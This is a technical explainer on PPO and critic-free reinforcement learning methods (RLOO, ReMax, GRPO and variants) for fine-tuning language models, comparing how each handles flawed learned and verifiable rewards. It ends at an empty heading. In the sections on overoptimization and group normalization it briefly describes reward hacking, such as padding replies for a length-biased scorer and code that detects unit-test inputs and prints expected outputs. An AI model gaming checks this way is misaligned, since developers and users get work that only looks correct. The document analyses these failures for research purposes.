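# PPO and critic-free methods under learned reward models and under verifiable rewards

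## PPO, critic-free methods and the two kinds of reward

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers use to fine-tune language models. A PPO run trains two models at once, the policy, which is the language model, and a critic, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Critic-free methods such as RLOO, ReMax and GRPO drop the critic and judge each response against the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Published comparisons differ on which approach works better. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that simple critic-free methods beat PPO when a learned reward model scored the responses. Some later studies found that PPO with a well-trained critic did better when the reward came from a program that checked the answers.

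The difference in reward is one proposed explanation for the split between the studies. A learned reward model is a neural network fitted to people's preferences, and it can be wrong in ways that training exploits. A program that compares an answer with a known solution makes different mistakes, and usually fewer. But Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that all of these algorithms run with either kind of reward. The split could therefore come from the reward or from anything else that differed between the studies.

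### The policy-gradient update

PPO and its critic-free rivals all belong to the policy-gradient family. A language model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Training repeats a cycle. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, a reward function scores the finished responses, and the training program adjusts the policy's parameters so that tokens from good responses become more probable and tokens from bad responses less so. In symbols, the change in the parameters θ is

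$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt and all the tokens before $a_t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that token. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. The number $A_t$ is the advantage, whose sign determines whether the token becomes more or less likely and whose size determines by how much.

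The simplest choice for $A_t$ is the raw reward of the whole response. That is the basic form of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams described in 1992. It is correct on average but very noisy. If every response to a prompt earns between 5 and 6 points, raw rewards push all of them up hard, and the informative difference of one point sits on top of a large common push. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect, removes the common part. It also leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1:

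$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The proof requires a baseline b that does not depend on the token in question or anything after it. Any such baseline is valid, and a good one can make a large difference. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model using REINFORCE with and without a baseline. Without the baseline, the gradients varied far more and the final reward was lower.

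The methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

### PPO: a critic, GAE and clipping

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to take several gradient steps on the same batch of experience without wrecking the policy. Their objective for each token is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

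The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the response was generated. With ε at 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once training has raised a good token's probability, or lowered a bad token's, by more than 20 per cent, because the objective is flat beyond that point. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the objective averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

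Lambert notes that many PPO and GRPO runs on language models take only one gradient step per batch. The ratio is exactly 1 at that step, so clipping has no effect and PPO reduces to a policy gradient with a critic.

The critic, written V, is a second network, usually about as large as the policy. It outputs a prediction at every token, and training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and the returns that follow. PPO turns the predictions into advantages by a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The formula, GAE for short, starts from the surprise at each step, meaning the reward received plus the change in the critic's prediction. It then adds up the present and later surprises with shrinking weights:

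$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

(The general formula also discounts distant rewards. Language-model training almost always leaves the discount out.)

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1. If a response earns a single reward R, at its end, then at λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is R − V(s_t), the observed reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. At λ = 0, a token in the middle of the response gets V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), the change in the critic's prediction when that token is added. The observed reward then enters only the last token's advantage, and it affects earlier tokens only through what the critic has already learned. Intermediate values of λ rely on the critic more than they may appear to. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models, and at that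 setting a token 100 positions before the end receives the final reward with a weight of 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

With λ = 1, the update is unbiased however inaccurate the critic is, but it is noisy. Lowering λ reduces the noise and biases the update only if the critic is inaccurate. So the case for using a critic depends heavily on how accurate it is.

Li and colleagues argue that language models do not need a critic. They measured a 7-billion-parameter run in which the critic and its training took up 46 per cent of the GPU memory. They argue that critics are worth using when the environment is random or when playing an episode to the end is slow. Neither condition holds for language models, because appending a token to a text has one certain result and a complete response usually takes seconds. The reward also arrives only once, after the last token. But this can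 also be a reason to use a critic. When one reward covers hundreds or thousands of tokens, something has to work out which of them mattered, and a good critic is one way to do that. Critic-free methods do not attempt this and give every token of a response the same advantage.

### RLOO, ReMax and GRPO

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples K responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other K − 1 as the baseline for each:

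$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} R_i$$

Because a response's baseline excludes its own reward, the baseline does not depend on the response and the proof above applies. Ahmadian and colleagues brought RLOO to preference training, taking the estimator from 2019 work by Wouter Kool, Herke van Hoof and Max Welling. They compare the baseline to a value function that has no parameters and is estimated again at each training step, which requires extra sampling.

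ReMax needs only one additional response per prompt. The policy writes one response by sampling and another greedily, which means taking the most probable token at every step. The greedy response's reward is the baseline:

$$A = R(\text{sampled response}) - R(\text{greedy response})$$

The greedy response does not depend on the sampled one, so this baseline too leaves the average update unchanged. Subtracting it compares the sampled response's reward with that of the policy's default answer. Because that default is a single response, its reward may be close to the policy's average or far from it.

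Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which introduced it for a mathematics model. For a group of G responses to one prompt,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and replaces the critic with this formula. Multiplying the numerator by G/(G − 1) gives the RLOO advantage exactly, so the main difference between the two advantages is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When almost all responses to a prompt are right, or almost all are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow. Lambert describes this as a bias that has some merit, because the policy may learn most from a prompt it solves only once in many attempts. Dr. GRPO, a later variant, drops the division, so its advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor.

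One more component affects the comparison. Most training on learned rewards adds a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the trained policy moves away from the model it started from. Ahmadian and colleagues write the penalized reward for a prompt x and response y as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and β sets the strength. PPO implementations usually charge this cost token by token inside the reward, so the critic learns to predict it as well. RLOO adds it up over the response and subtracts the total from the reward. GRPO leaves the reward alone and puts the penalty into the loss as a separate term. According to Lambert, the penalty has become less common as training has moved to verifiable rewards, and many such runs switch it off. A comparison between "PPO" and "GRPO" may therefore also be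 a comparison between two placements of the penalty, or between having one and not.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

A learned reward model begins with pairs. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. People find this easier than writing an ideal response or giving a mark out of ten, but it yields only a list of winners and losers, and the policy-gradient formula needs a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

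$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response wins 73 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88 per cent. To fit the scores, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. Training then minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the collected pairs, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

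In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress that preference data identify only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 3.6 means nothing on its own. This doesn't affect RLOO, ReMax and GRPO, because their subtraction step cancels any constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt, but a PPO critic has to learn that constant.

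The finished network scores any text, including kinds the annotators never compared, such as a fluent falsehood, a page of repeated phrases or an answer in an unfamiliar style. Those scores look the same as any others. The training pairs also don't show which feature of the winner earned the preference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is more accurate but also longer and more cautious, and this pair alone can't show which of those qualities mattered. Many varied pairs rule out some explanations but seldom leave only one.

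### Rewards computed by a program

For some tasks, a program called a verifier can check the response. In mathematics, the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the reward is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise, and GRPO normalizes these rewards within each group. For code, the verifier runs the submitted program on unit tests, each of which compares the program's output for one input with the expected output. The reward may be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or it may be the fraction of tests that pass.

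A verifiable reward requires no comparison data or learned reward model. A longer or more polite solution earns nothing extra. But an answer check ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess scores as well as a correct derivation, and passing unit tests doesn't show that code works on untested inputs.

An answer check also often gives responses to the same prompt the same reward, because it returns one of two values, whereas scores from a learned reward model almost never tie. If the policy answers a hard question four times and is wrong each time, an answer check gives 0, 0, 0 and 0, which provides no learning signal for GRPO. A learned reward model might give 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57, and training moves the policy towards the first wrong answer and away from the last. This helps if the first answer is closer to being right, but if it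 is only better presented, the policy learns to improve its presentation rather than its reasoning.

### One prompt, four responses

Now let one of four responses be correct, so that an answer check gives 1, 0, 0, 0. Leaving out any KL penalty, the methods produce these advantages:

| Method | Baseline | Correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | mean of the other three rewards | 1 | −0.33 |
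| GRPO | group mean of 0.25, then division by 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| PPO with λ = 1, critic predicting 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| ReMax, greedy response correct | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ReMax, greedy response wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The GRPO row uses the population standard deviation. Lambert's sample code uses the version that divides by G − 1, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

RLOO, GRPO and PPO differ here only in scale. All three give the correct response an advantage three times as large as a wrong one's, with the opposite sign. A fixed difference in scale hardly matters, since changing the learning rate can undo it, but GRPO's scale varies with the prompt. If two of the four responses are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of 1 and RLOO gives 0.67. If one response out of 64 is correct, GRPO gives it 7.9 and RLOO still gives 1. ReMax differs more because its baseline, the greedy response's reward,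 is either 0 or 1. When the greedy response is correct, correct samples have zero advantage and the policy learns only from wrong ones.

If all four responses fail, RLOO and GRPO make no update. With the critic's prediction of 0.25, each response still gets an advantage of −0.25, so PPO makes all four less likely. Training also lowers the critic's prediction for this prompt.

The PPO row also doesn't show what a critic can add, because it holds the prediction at 0.25 throughout. A working critic revises its prediction as the response grows. Suppose a wrong solution starts well and the prediction climbs to 0.5, then an algebra mistake drops it to 0.1. At λ = 1, the mistake and the tokens just before it get an advantage of −0.5, and the tokens after it get −0.1. At λ = 0, the mistake gets −0.4 and its neighbours get roughly zero, so the penalty falls on the mistake and not on the sound steps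 before it. If the critic had misjudged a sound step as a mistake, λ = 0 would have penalised that step in the same way.

### Errors in the reward and overoptimization

Both kinds of reward make mistakes, and the type of mistake matters at least as much as the number. Random errors are unrelated to the features of a response. If an answer check flips one verdict in ten at random, correct answers still get more reward on average. The policy learns more slowly, but no style of answer gets extra reward from the flips. Systematic errors consistently favour some feature. If a reward model overrates confident language, a policy that samples many responses and reinforces the high-scoring ones will learn to use more of it, even though nobody intended this. Training can therefore make a systematic error common even if it was rare in the policy's initial responses.

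A common example is a bias towards length. Suppose annotators tended to prefer fuller answers, mostly for good reason, and the reward model learned to treat length itself as a sign of quality. A customer asks a shop's chatbot when it opens on Sunday. Early in training, the replies grow from "10" to "We open at 10 on Sundays and close at 4", which raises the score and helps the customer. Later, the policy adds the weekday hours, a paragraph on the shop's history and a warm closing remark. These additions raise the score further but make the opening time harder to find.

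The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the gold reward is what the developers actually wanted, in this case the customer's satisfaction. Overoptimization is the stage at which further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same definition and calls overoptimization an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

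The gold reward is hard to observe because a person would have to judge every response at every stage, so the standard experiment uses a substitute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaces the human annotators with one fixed reward model and trains smaller proxy models on its preferences. It then trains a policy against a proxy and tracks both models' scores as the policy moves away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The gold score first rises, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then falls, while the proxy score continues to climb. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the amount of preference data also fixed, the curves changed smoothly enough with proxy model size to predict how high the gold score would peak. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far enough to reach the decline, but it does not correct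 the proxy.

A verifiable reward is also a proxy. Unit tests, for example, are a proxy for a working program, and a submission that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs receives full reward without solving the problem. Verifiable rewards usually leave less room for such exploits than learned reward models do, and how much room depends on the quality of the tests.

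## What each method's update does with an imperfect reward

Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, so two methods that differ only in their baselines optimize the same proxy reward on average, including its errors. PPO and critic-free methods can therefore respond differently to a flawed reward only through parts of their updates other than the baseline, mainly GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the placement of the KL penalty, and PPO's λ when it is below 1.

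### The target that PPO and RLOO share

Suppose a policy chooses between a short reply and a padded one, and p is the probability of the padded one. The reward model scores the short reply 1.0 and the padded reply 1.3. If a single parameter, the log-odds of padding, controls the choice, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for the padded reply and −p for the short one. With a baseline b, the average update is

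$$p(1-p)(1.3-b) \;-\; (1-p)\,p\,(1.0-b) \;=\; 0.3\,p(1-p)$$

The baseline b doesn't change the average update, so it can't correct an error in the reward. At p = 0.5, the average update is +0.075 whether b is 0, the average reward of 1.15, or a broken critic's guess of 40. If users would actually rate the short reply 1.0 and the padded one 0.8, training on those gold rewards would give an average update of −0.05.

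More generally, write the proxy reward as r = g + e, the gold reward plus an error. The average update then has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] \;=\; \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[g] \;+\; \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[e]$$

An error in the reward does not change the expected update if it is the same for every response to a prompt. Random error unrelated to the response does not change it either, although it makes individual updates noisier. A systematic error that varies across responses does change the expected update, and the change is the same for all methods that differ only in their baseline.

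At λ = 1, PPO's critic is only a baseline, as is RLOO's average reward over the other responses. So, clipping aside, the two methods optimize the same proxy reward. Dr. GRPO does too, since its advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor.

A good critic does not help PPO correct for a bad reward either. Training fits the critic to the proxy reward, so a perfect critic predicts 1.3 for the padded reply. A better baseline does reduce noise, and He, Xia and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that PPO may outperform GRPO, ReMax and RLOO partly for this reason. They also prove that a single reward for the whole response gives an unbiased gradient even if the true rewards belong to individual tokens, as long as the response's reward is their sum. A critic is therefore not necessary just because the only reward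 comes at the end, though it may still be useful.

Two runs with the same average update can still produce different policies, because noise sends them along different paths and clipping affects the updates once a run takes several gradient steps per batch. Many PPO implementations also standardize advantages, usually across the whole batch. This scales every prompt's advantages by the same factor, much like changing the learning rate, whereas GRPO's factor differs from prompt to prompt.

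### Group normalization and close scores

If a learned reward model scores four responses 2.00, 2.02, 1.98 and 2.00, the mean is 2.00 and the standard deviation is 0.014, so GRPO's advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. RLOO compares the 2.02 response with the average of the other three, 1.993, and gives it an advantage of about 0.027. If the scores were 2, 4, 0 and 2 instead, GRPO's advantages would be the same, but RLOO's advantage for the best response would rise to 2.67.

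Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 0.04 between the best and worst responses in the close group means that annotators would prefer the best one 51 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent in the wide group. GRPO gives the near coin-flip as much weight as the clear preference. The policy can therefore learn real differences in quality from prompts that RLOO almost ignores, but if the small gaps come from the reward model's slight bias toward longer sentences, it learns to write longer sentences instead.

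The division also caps the effect of large errors. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores one response 60 and the other three 2. RLOO gives the overrated response an advantage of 58. GRPO gives it 1.73, because no response in a group of G can have an advantage above √(G − 1). The division therefore makes training more sensitive to small errors and less sensitive to huge ones, and which effect matters more depends on the mistakes a given reward model makes. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the division also means that a small change in the reward model alters each advantage nonlinearly, through the scores of the whole group. For advantages computed without the division, the paper can calculate exactly how far the reward model would have to change to flip an advantage's sign.

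An answer check cannot produce scores as close as 2.00 and 2.02. Unless all the responses in a group get the same score, in which case there is no update, the standard deviation is at least √(G − 1)/G, its value when one response differs from the rest. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it multiplies the differences by at most about 2.3 in a group of four, 3 in a group of eight and 8 in a group of 64, compared with 71 in the close group above. With learned scores, the only limit on this multiplier is a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator.

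*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the 0/1 case. Under GRPO, a prompt's update equals σ, the standard deviation of its rewards, times the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong responses. Without the division the factor is σ². For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, σ is 0.5, and for one it solves 2 per cent of the time, σ is 0.14. The evenly split prompt therefore gets 3.6 times the weight of the hard one under GRPO and 13 times under Dr. GRPO. (DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards the unanimous groups.)

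### Noise at low reward variance

Small score differences are more dangerous when part of the reward is random. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, split the reward into an average for each response plus noise with variance σ_ε², meaning the amount by which the reward would vary if the same response were scored again. They prove a lower limit on the squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate for one prompt:

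$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\mathrm{RV}}\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s\rVert^2$$

Here K is the number of responses, RV is the total variance of their rewards, and s is the gradient of a response's log-probability. Without the division, the denominator no longer contains RV.

Suppose an AI judge's scores for the same text have a variance of 0.01. The ratio σ_ε²/RV is about 0.01 on a prompt where the responses' true average scores have a variance of 1, and 0.99 on a prompt where that variance is 0.0001. GRPO's error floor is therefore about 100 times higher on the second prompt, where there is almost nothing to learn. The ratio cannot exceed 1 because RV includes the noise variance.

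For a deterministic reward, σ_ε is zero and so is the lower limit. The result therefore does not cover the errors of an ordinary learned reward model, which gives the same text the same score every time. Those errors are repeatable, which also makes them exploitable. The result does apply to sampled verdicts from an AI judge, unreliable unit tests and environments with random events.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model learns less from prompts whose rewards vary little. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and kept only a quarter of the prompts at each step. The model solved 21.1 per cent of the puzzles when trained on the highest-variance quarter and 11.0 per cent when trained on the lowest. This supports the idea that low-variance prompts carry little signal. But rules computed the rewards, so the result doesn't show what GRPO would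 do when a learned reward model gives responses close scores.

### What GRPO optimizes

If the reward is deterministic and the group is very large, the standard deviation of the rewards is a fixed number for each prompt. Dividing by it changes the prompt's weight without changing which of its responses become more likely. In small groups, the standard deviation depends on the response whose advantage GRPO is computing, so dividing by it changes the objective.

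In the extreme case of two responses per prompt, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the advantages are always +1 and −1, whatever the gap between the rewards. Instead of maximizing the average score, GRPO then maximizes the chance that a response outscores another from the same policy. Suppose a plain style always scores 1.0, while an ambitious style scores 1.1 four times in five and −5 otherwise. The ambitious style averages −0.12, so RLOO moves the policy towards the plain one. But the ambitious style wins 80 per cent of comparisons with the plain one, so GRPO with pairs moves the policy towards the ambitious style.

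With 0/1 rewards and large groups, the change is milder. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculates the advantages for a prompt with success probability p as √((1 − p)/p) for a correct response and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. Putting them together gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;=\; \nabla\, \big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

This objective rises whenever p rises, so on any single prompt a more accurate policy still scores higher under GRPO. It differs from plain accuracy when improving on one prompt means doing worse on another, because raising one prompt's success rate from 1 to 2 per cent counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50 to 51.

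Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also distort a reward that contains no mistakes. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast real events, using a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. All forecasts in a group share the same outcome, which is uncertain when the model writes them. The forecasts' scores may vary more under one outcome than under the other, and GRPO then gives less weight to the outcome with the wider spread. In large groups, training pushes the forecast for each outcome towards a value proportional to its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 when it happens and 0.2 when it doesn't, the model learns to forecast about 82 per cent. In the *AlphaBet* experiments, the division made the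 probability forecasts worse and barely changed how often the top forecast was right.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found a similar shift with a reward that includes a bonus for diverse answers. In its calculations, normalization moves the probability at which training settles by up to 0.19. Trained 9-billion-parameter policies settled within 0.01 of the predicted values for groups of four and eight.

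### Experiments that remove the division

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found the largest effect. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the model explores through text. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned 0. Wang added a small bonus for predicting the next observation correctly, which fixed rules scored. When every attempt at a task fails, the bonus can supply most of the variation in the group's rewards. If c is the bonus coefficient and s_i the prediction score, then

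$$\frac{c\,s_i - c\,\bar s}{c\,\sigma_s} \;=\; \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The division cancels the bonus's coefficient, so lowering the coefficient does not reduce the bonus's influence. Wang tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the success rate ended at 1 per cent or lower each time. The policy had learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly. When Wang kept the coefficient at 0.1 and removed only the division, the success rate was 51.6 per cent, close to the 49.5 per cent of ordinary GRPO without a bonus.

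Wang also replaced the bonus with random values that had the same variance but that the policy could not influence. Success fell to 23.4 per cent, but the policy never collapsed. Magnifying the random values slowed learning, whereas magnifying the bonus trained the policy to increase it. Most of these figures come from single runs, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is small next to the gap between 1 and 52 per cent. The experiment did not involve a learned reward model, but such a model produces the same kind of small, continuous differences whenever the responses to a prompt are about equally good.

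When the reward was a plain answer check, removing the division made little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6 per cent accuracy. A variant without the division, which also changed how the loss handles response length, reached 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs. Its gain over standard GRPO was about as large as the spread between those runs. This fits the limit on how far GRPO can magnify 0/1 rewards.

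Removing the division can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one rule-based reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Without the division, average accuracy fell from 30.18 to 29.26 per cent over five runs, and the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76.33 per cent to zero. A likely reason is that when all the responses in a group make equally good calls, only the format reward varies, and the division magnifies that variation. The same magnification hurt the household agent, but here it was useful because the developers wanted the format.

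*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a more general argument for dividing by the standard deviation. It treats a prompt's reward variance as an estimate of how sharply its gradient changes, so the division gives larger steps where the objective is smoother. Under its assumptions, the paper proves that GRPO converges faster than REINFORCE without normalization. The speedup requires that curvature differ between prompts and that training on one prompt not interfere much with the others. The proof concerns how quickly training increases the reward it is given, so if that reward is wrong, faster training also reaches the reward's errors sooner.

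*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) raises this concern for image generators, arguing that small standard deviations exaggerate the advantages and make reward hacking, the exploitation of reward errors, more likely. It suggests remedies such as dropping prompts with low reward variance and using reward models that separate good and bad images more clearly.

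### Replacing scores with ranks

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) goes further than GRPO and discards the size of the score differences. The best response in a group gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. Four responses therefore get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, whether their scores span 0.04 points or 4. The argument for this is that a reward model trained on preference data is more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is.

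The experiments trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with learned reward models, using eight responses per prompt. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the training steps. GPT-5 compared the two methods' responses at the same training steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model at a middle sampling temperature, GOPO won 52 to 59 per cent of the comparisons on summaries and 46 to 56 per cent on chat.

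Part of GOPO's improvement over GRPO may come from larger updates. With eight responses per prompt, GOPO's squared advantages average 1.71 times GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues report that its KL divergence also grows faster. When they compared the final GRPO policy with an earlier GOPO policy that had about the same validation reward, GOPO won only 50 to 53 per cent of the time. So most of the gain seems to come from faster training, which GRPO might also have achieved with a higher learning rate.

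The argument for ranks is also weakest when scores are close, which is where ranks change the update most. A reward model may order responses more reliably than it measures the distance between them, but a difference of 0.02 between two scores implies that either response is almost equally likely to be the better one. GOPO still gives their order the same weight as any other.

### The KL penalty in reward units

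GRPO normalizes the reward and then subtracts the KL penalty separately. For one prompt in a large group, with the mean m and standard deviation σ held fixed during the step, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{r-m}{\sigma}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Multiplying the whole expression by σ does not move its maximum, and gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - m - \beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Measured in the original reward units, the penalty's coefficient is therefore βσ. Vojnovic and Yun reach the same result by working out where GRPO training comes to rest. With β at 0.04, which they give as a default in a widely used training library, the effective coefficient varies a great deal:

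| Rewards for one prompt | σ | Effective coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Close scores of 2.00, 2.02, 1.98, 2.00 | 0.014 | 0.0006 |
| Answer check, half the responses correct | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Learned scores with moderate spread | 1 | 0.04 |
| Learned scores with wide spread | 5 | 0.2 |

PPO and RLOO usually put the penalty inside the reward, with coefficient β. At the same nominal β, GRPO's penalty is weaker than theirs when σ is below 1 and stronger when σ is above 1. Because the scale of a learned reward is partly conventional, GRPO's penalty can be weaker than theirs under one reward model and stronger under another. If a developer multiplies all rewards by 10, the penalty in PPO and RLOO becomes ten times weaker relative to the reward, while GRPO's balance stays the same. This difference disappears if GRPO's penalty goes inside the reward before normalization, because dividing by σ then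 scales both the reward and the penalty.

The coefficient also changes during training. As the policy's responses become more similar, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens. This may happen when the policy has already moved far from its starting point.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the starting model gives each a probability of 50 per cent, and the reward model scores them 2.02 and 1.98. With β at 0.04 and the KL penalty inside the reward, as in PPO and RLOO, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the first answer by e^(0.04/0.04), or about 2.7, which raises its probability to 73 per cent. For GRPO with large groups, the formula from Vojnovic and Yun gives a probability above 99.8 per cent for any gap, however small. Part of the difference arises because GRPO's estimate of the KL divergence has a different gradient from the usual penalty. If the 0.04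 gap is a mistake, the penalty limits its effect in PPO and RLOO but hardly at all in GRPO. Real runs stop long before reaching these end points, so only KL measurements from matched runs can show how much of the difference appears in practice.

With an answer check, GRPO's division by the standard deviation always weakens the penalty relative to the reward. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5, so the division at least halves the penalty. Mroueh derives where the success rate settles when training repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights. For a prompt that the starting model solves 20 per cent of the time, with a deliberately strong penalty of β = 1, the formula gives about 68 per cent for GRPO and 40 per cent without the division. The weaker penalty helps here if the verifier is right.

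### The critic's errors when λ is below 1

The shared-target argument covers PPO only at λ = 1. To see what changes below that, take a token n steps before the last one and collect the terms of the GAE formula:

$$A_t \;=\; \lambda^{n} R \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lambda^{\,j-1}\,V(s_{t+j}) \;-\; V(s_t)$$

For a token n steps before the end, the final reward has weight λⁿ, and the critic's later predictions have the rest. At λ = 0.95, the reward's weight is about 0.05 for a token 60 steps before the end and about 10⁻¹¹ for one 500 steps before it. Most of the remaining weight is on the critic's predictions over the next 20 tokens or so.

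The last term, V(s_t), is an ordinary baseline, so errors in it cancel on average. Errors in the later predictions do not cancel, because the token at position t affects which text follows. Suppose the critic overrates any solution that contains the word "clearly" by 0.2, although the word has no effect on the final reward. At λ = 0.95, the token that introduces the word gets an undeserved advantage of 0.2 if it appears 500 steps before the end, and 0.08 if it appears 10 steps before the end. At λ = 1, it gets no undeserved advantage in either case.

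The critic is therefore a second source of systematic error, on top of the reward. Unlike a frozen reward model, however, it continues to be corrected during training. As the policy uses "clearly" more often, the critic trains on more solutions in which the word did not increase the reward, and the extra 0.2 should shrink if the critic learns quickly enough. The critic is probably least accurate at the start, which is one reason some developers pretrain it.

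Relying on the critic can also help with a noisy reward. If a verifier reverses one verdict in ten at random, a critic trained on many responses still predicts roughly their average reward, so a low λ reduces the effect of any single wrong verdict on earlier tokens. It does not protect against systematic errors that the critic can learn. A critic might fail to learn a rare exploit that is hard to recognize from unfinished text. A low λ would then slow the policy's discovery of that exploit, but it would slow the discovery of a rare good solution just as much.

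### What to expect under each kind of reward

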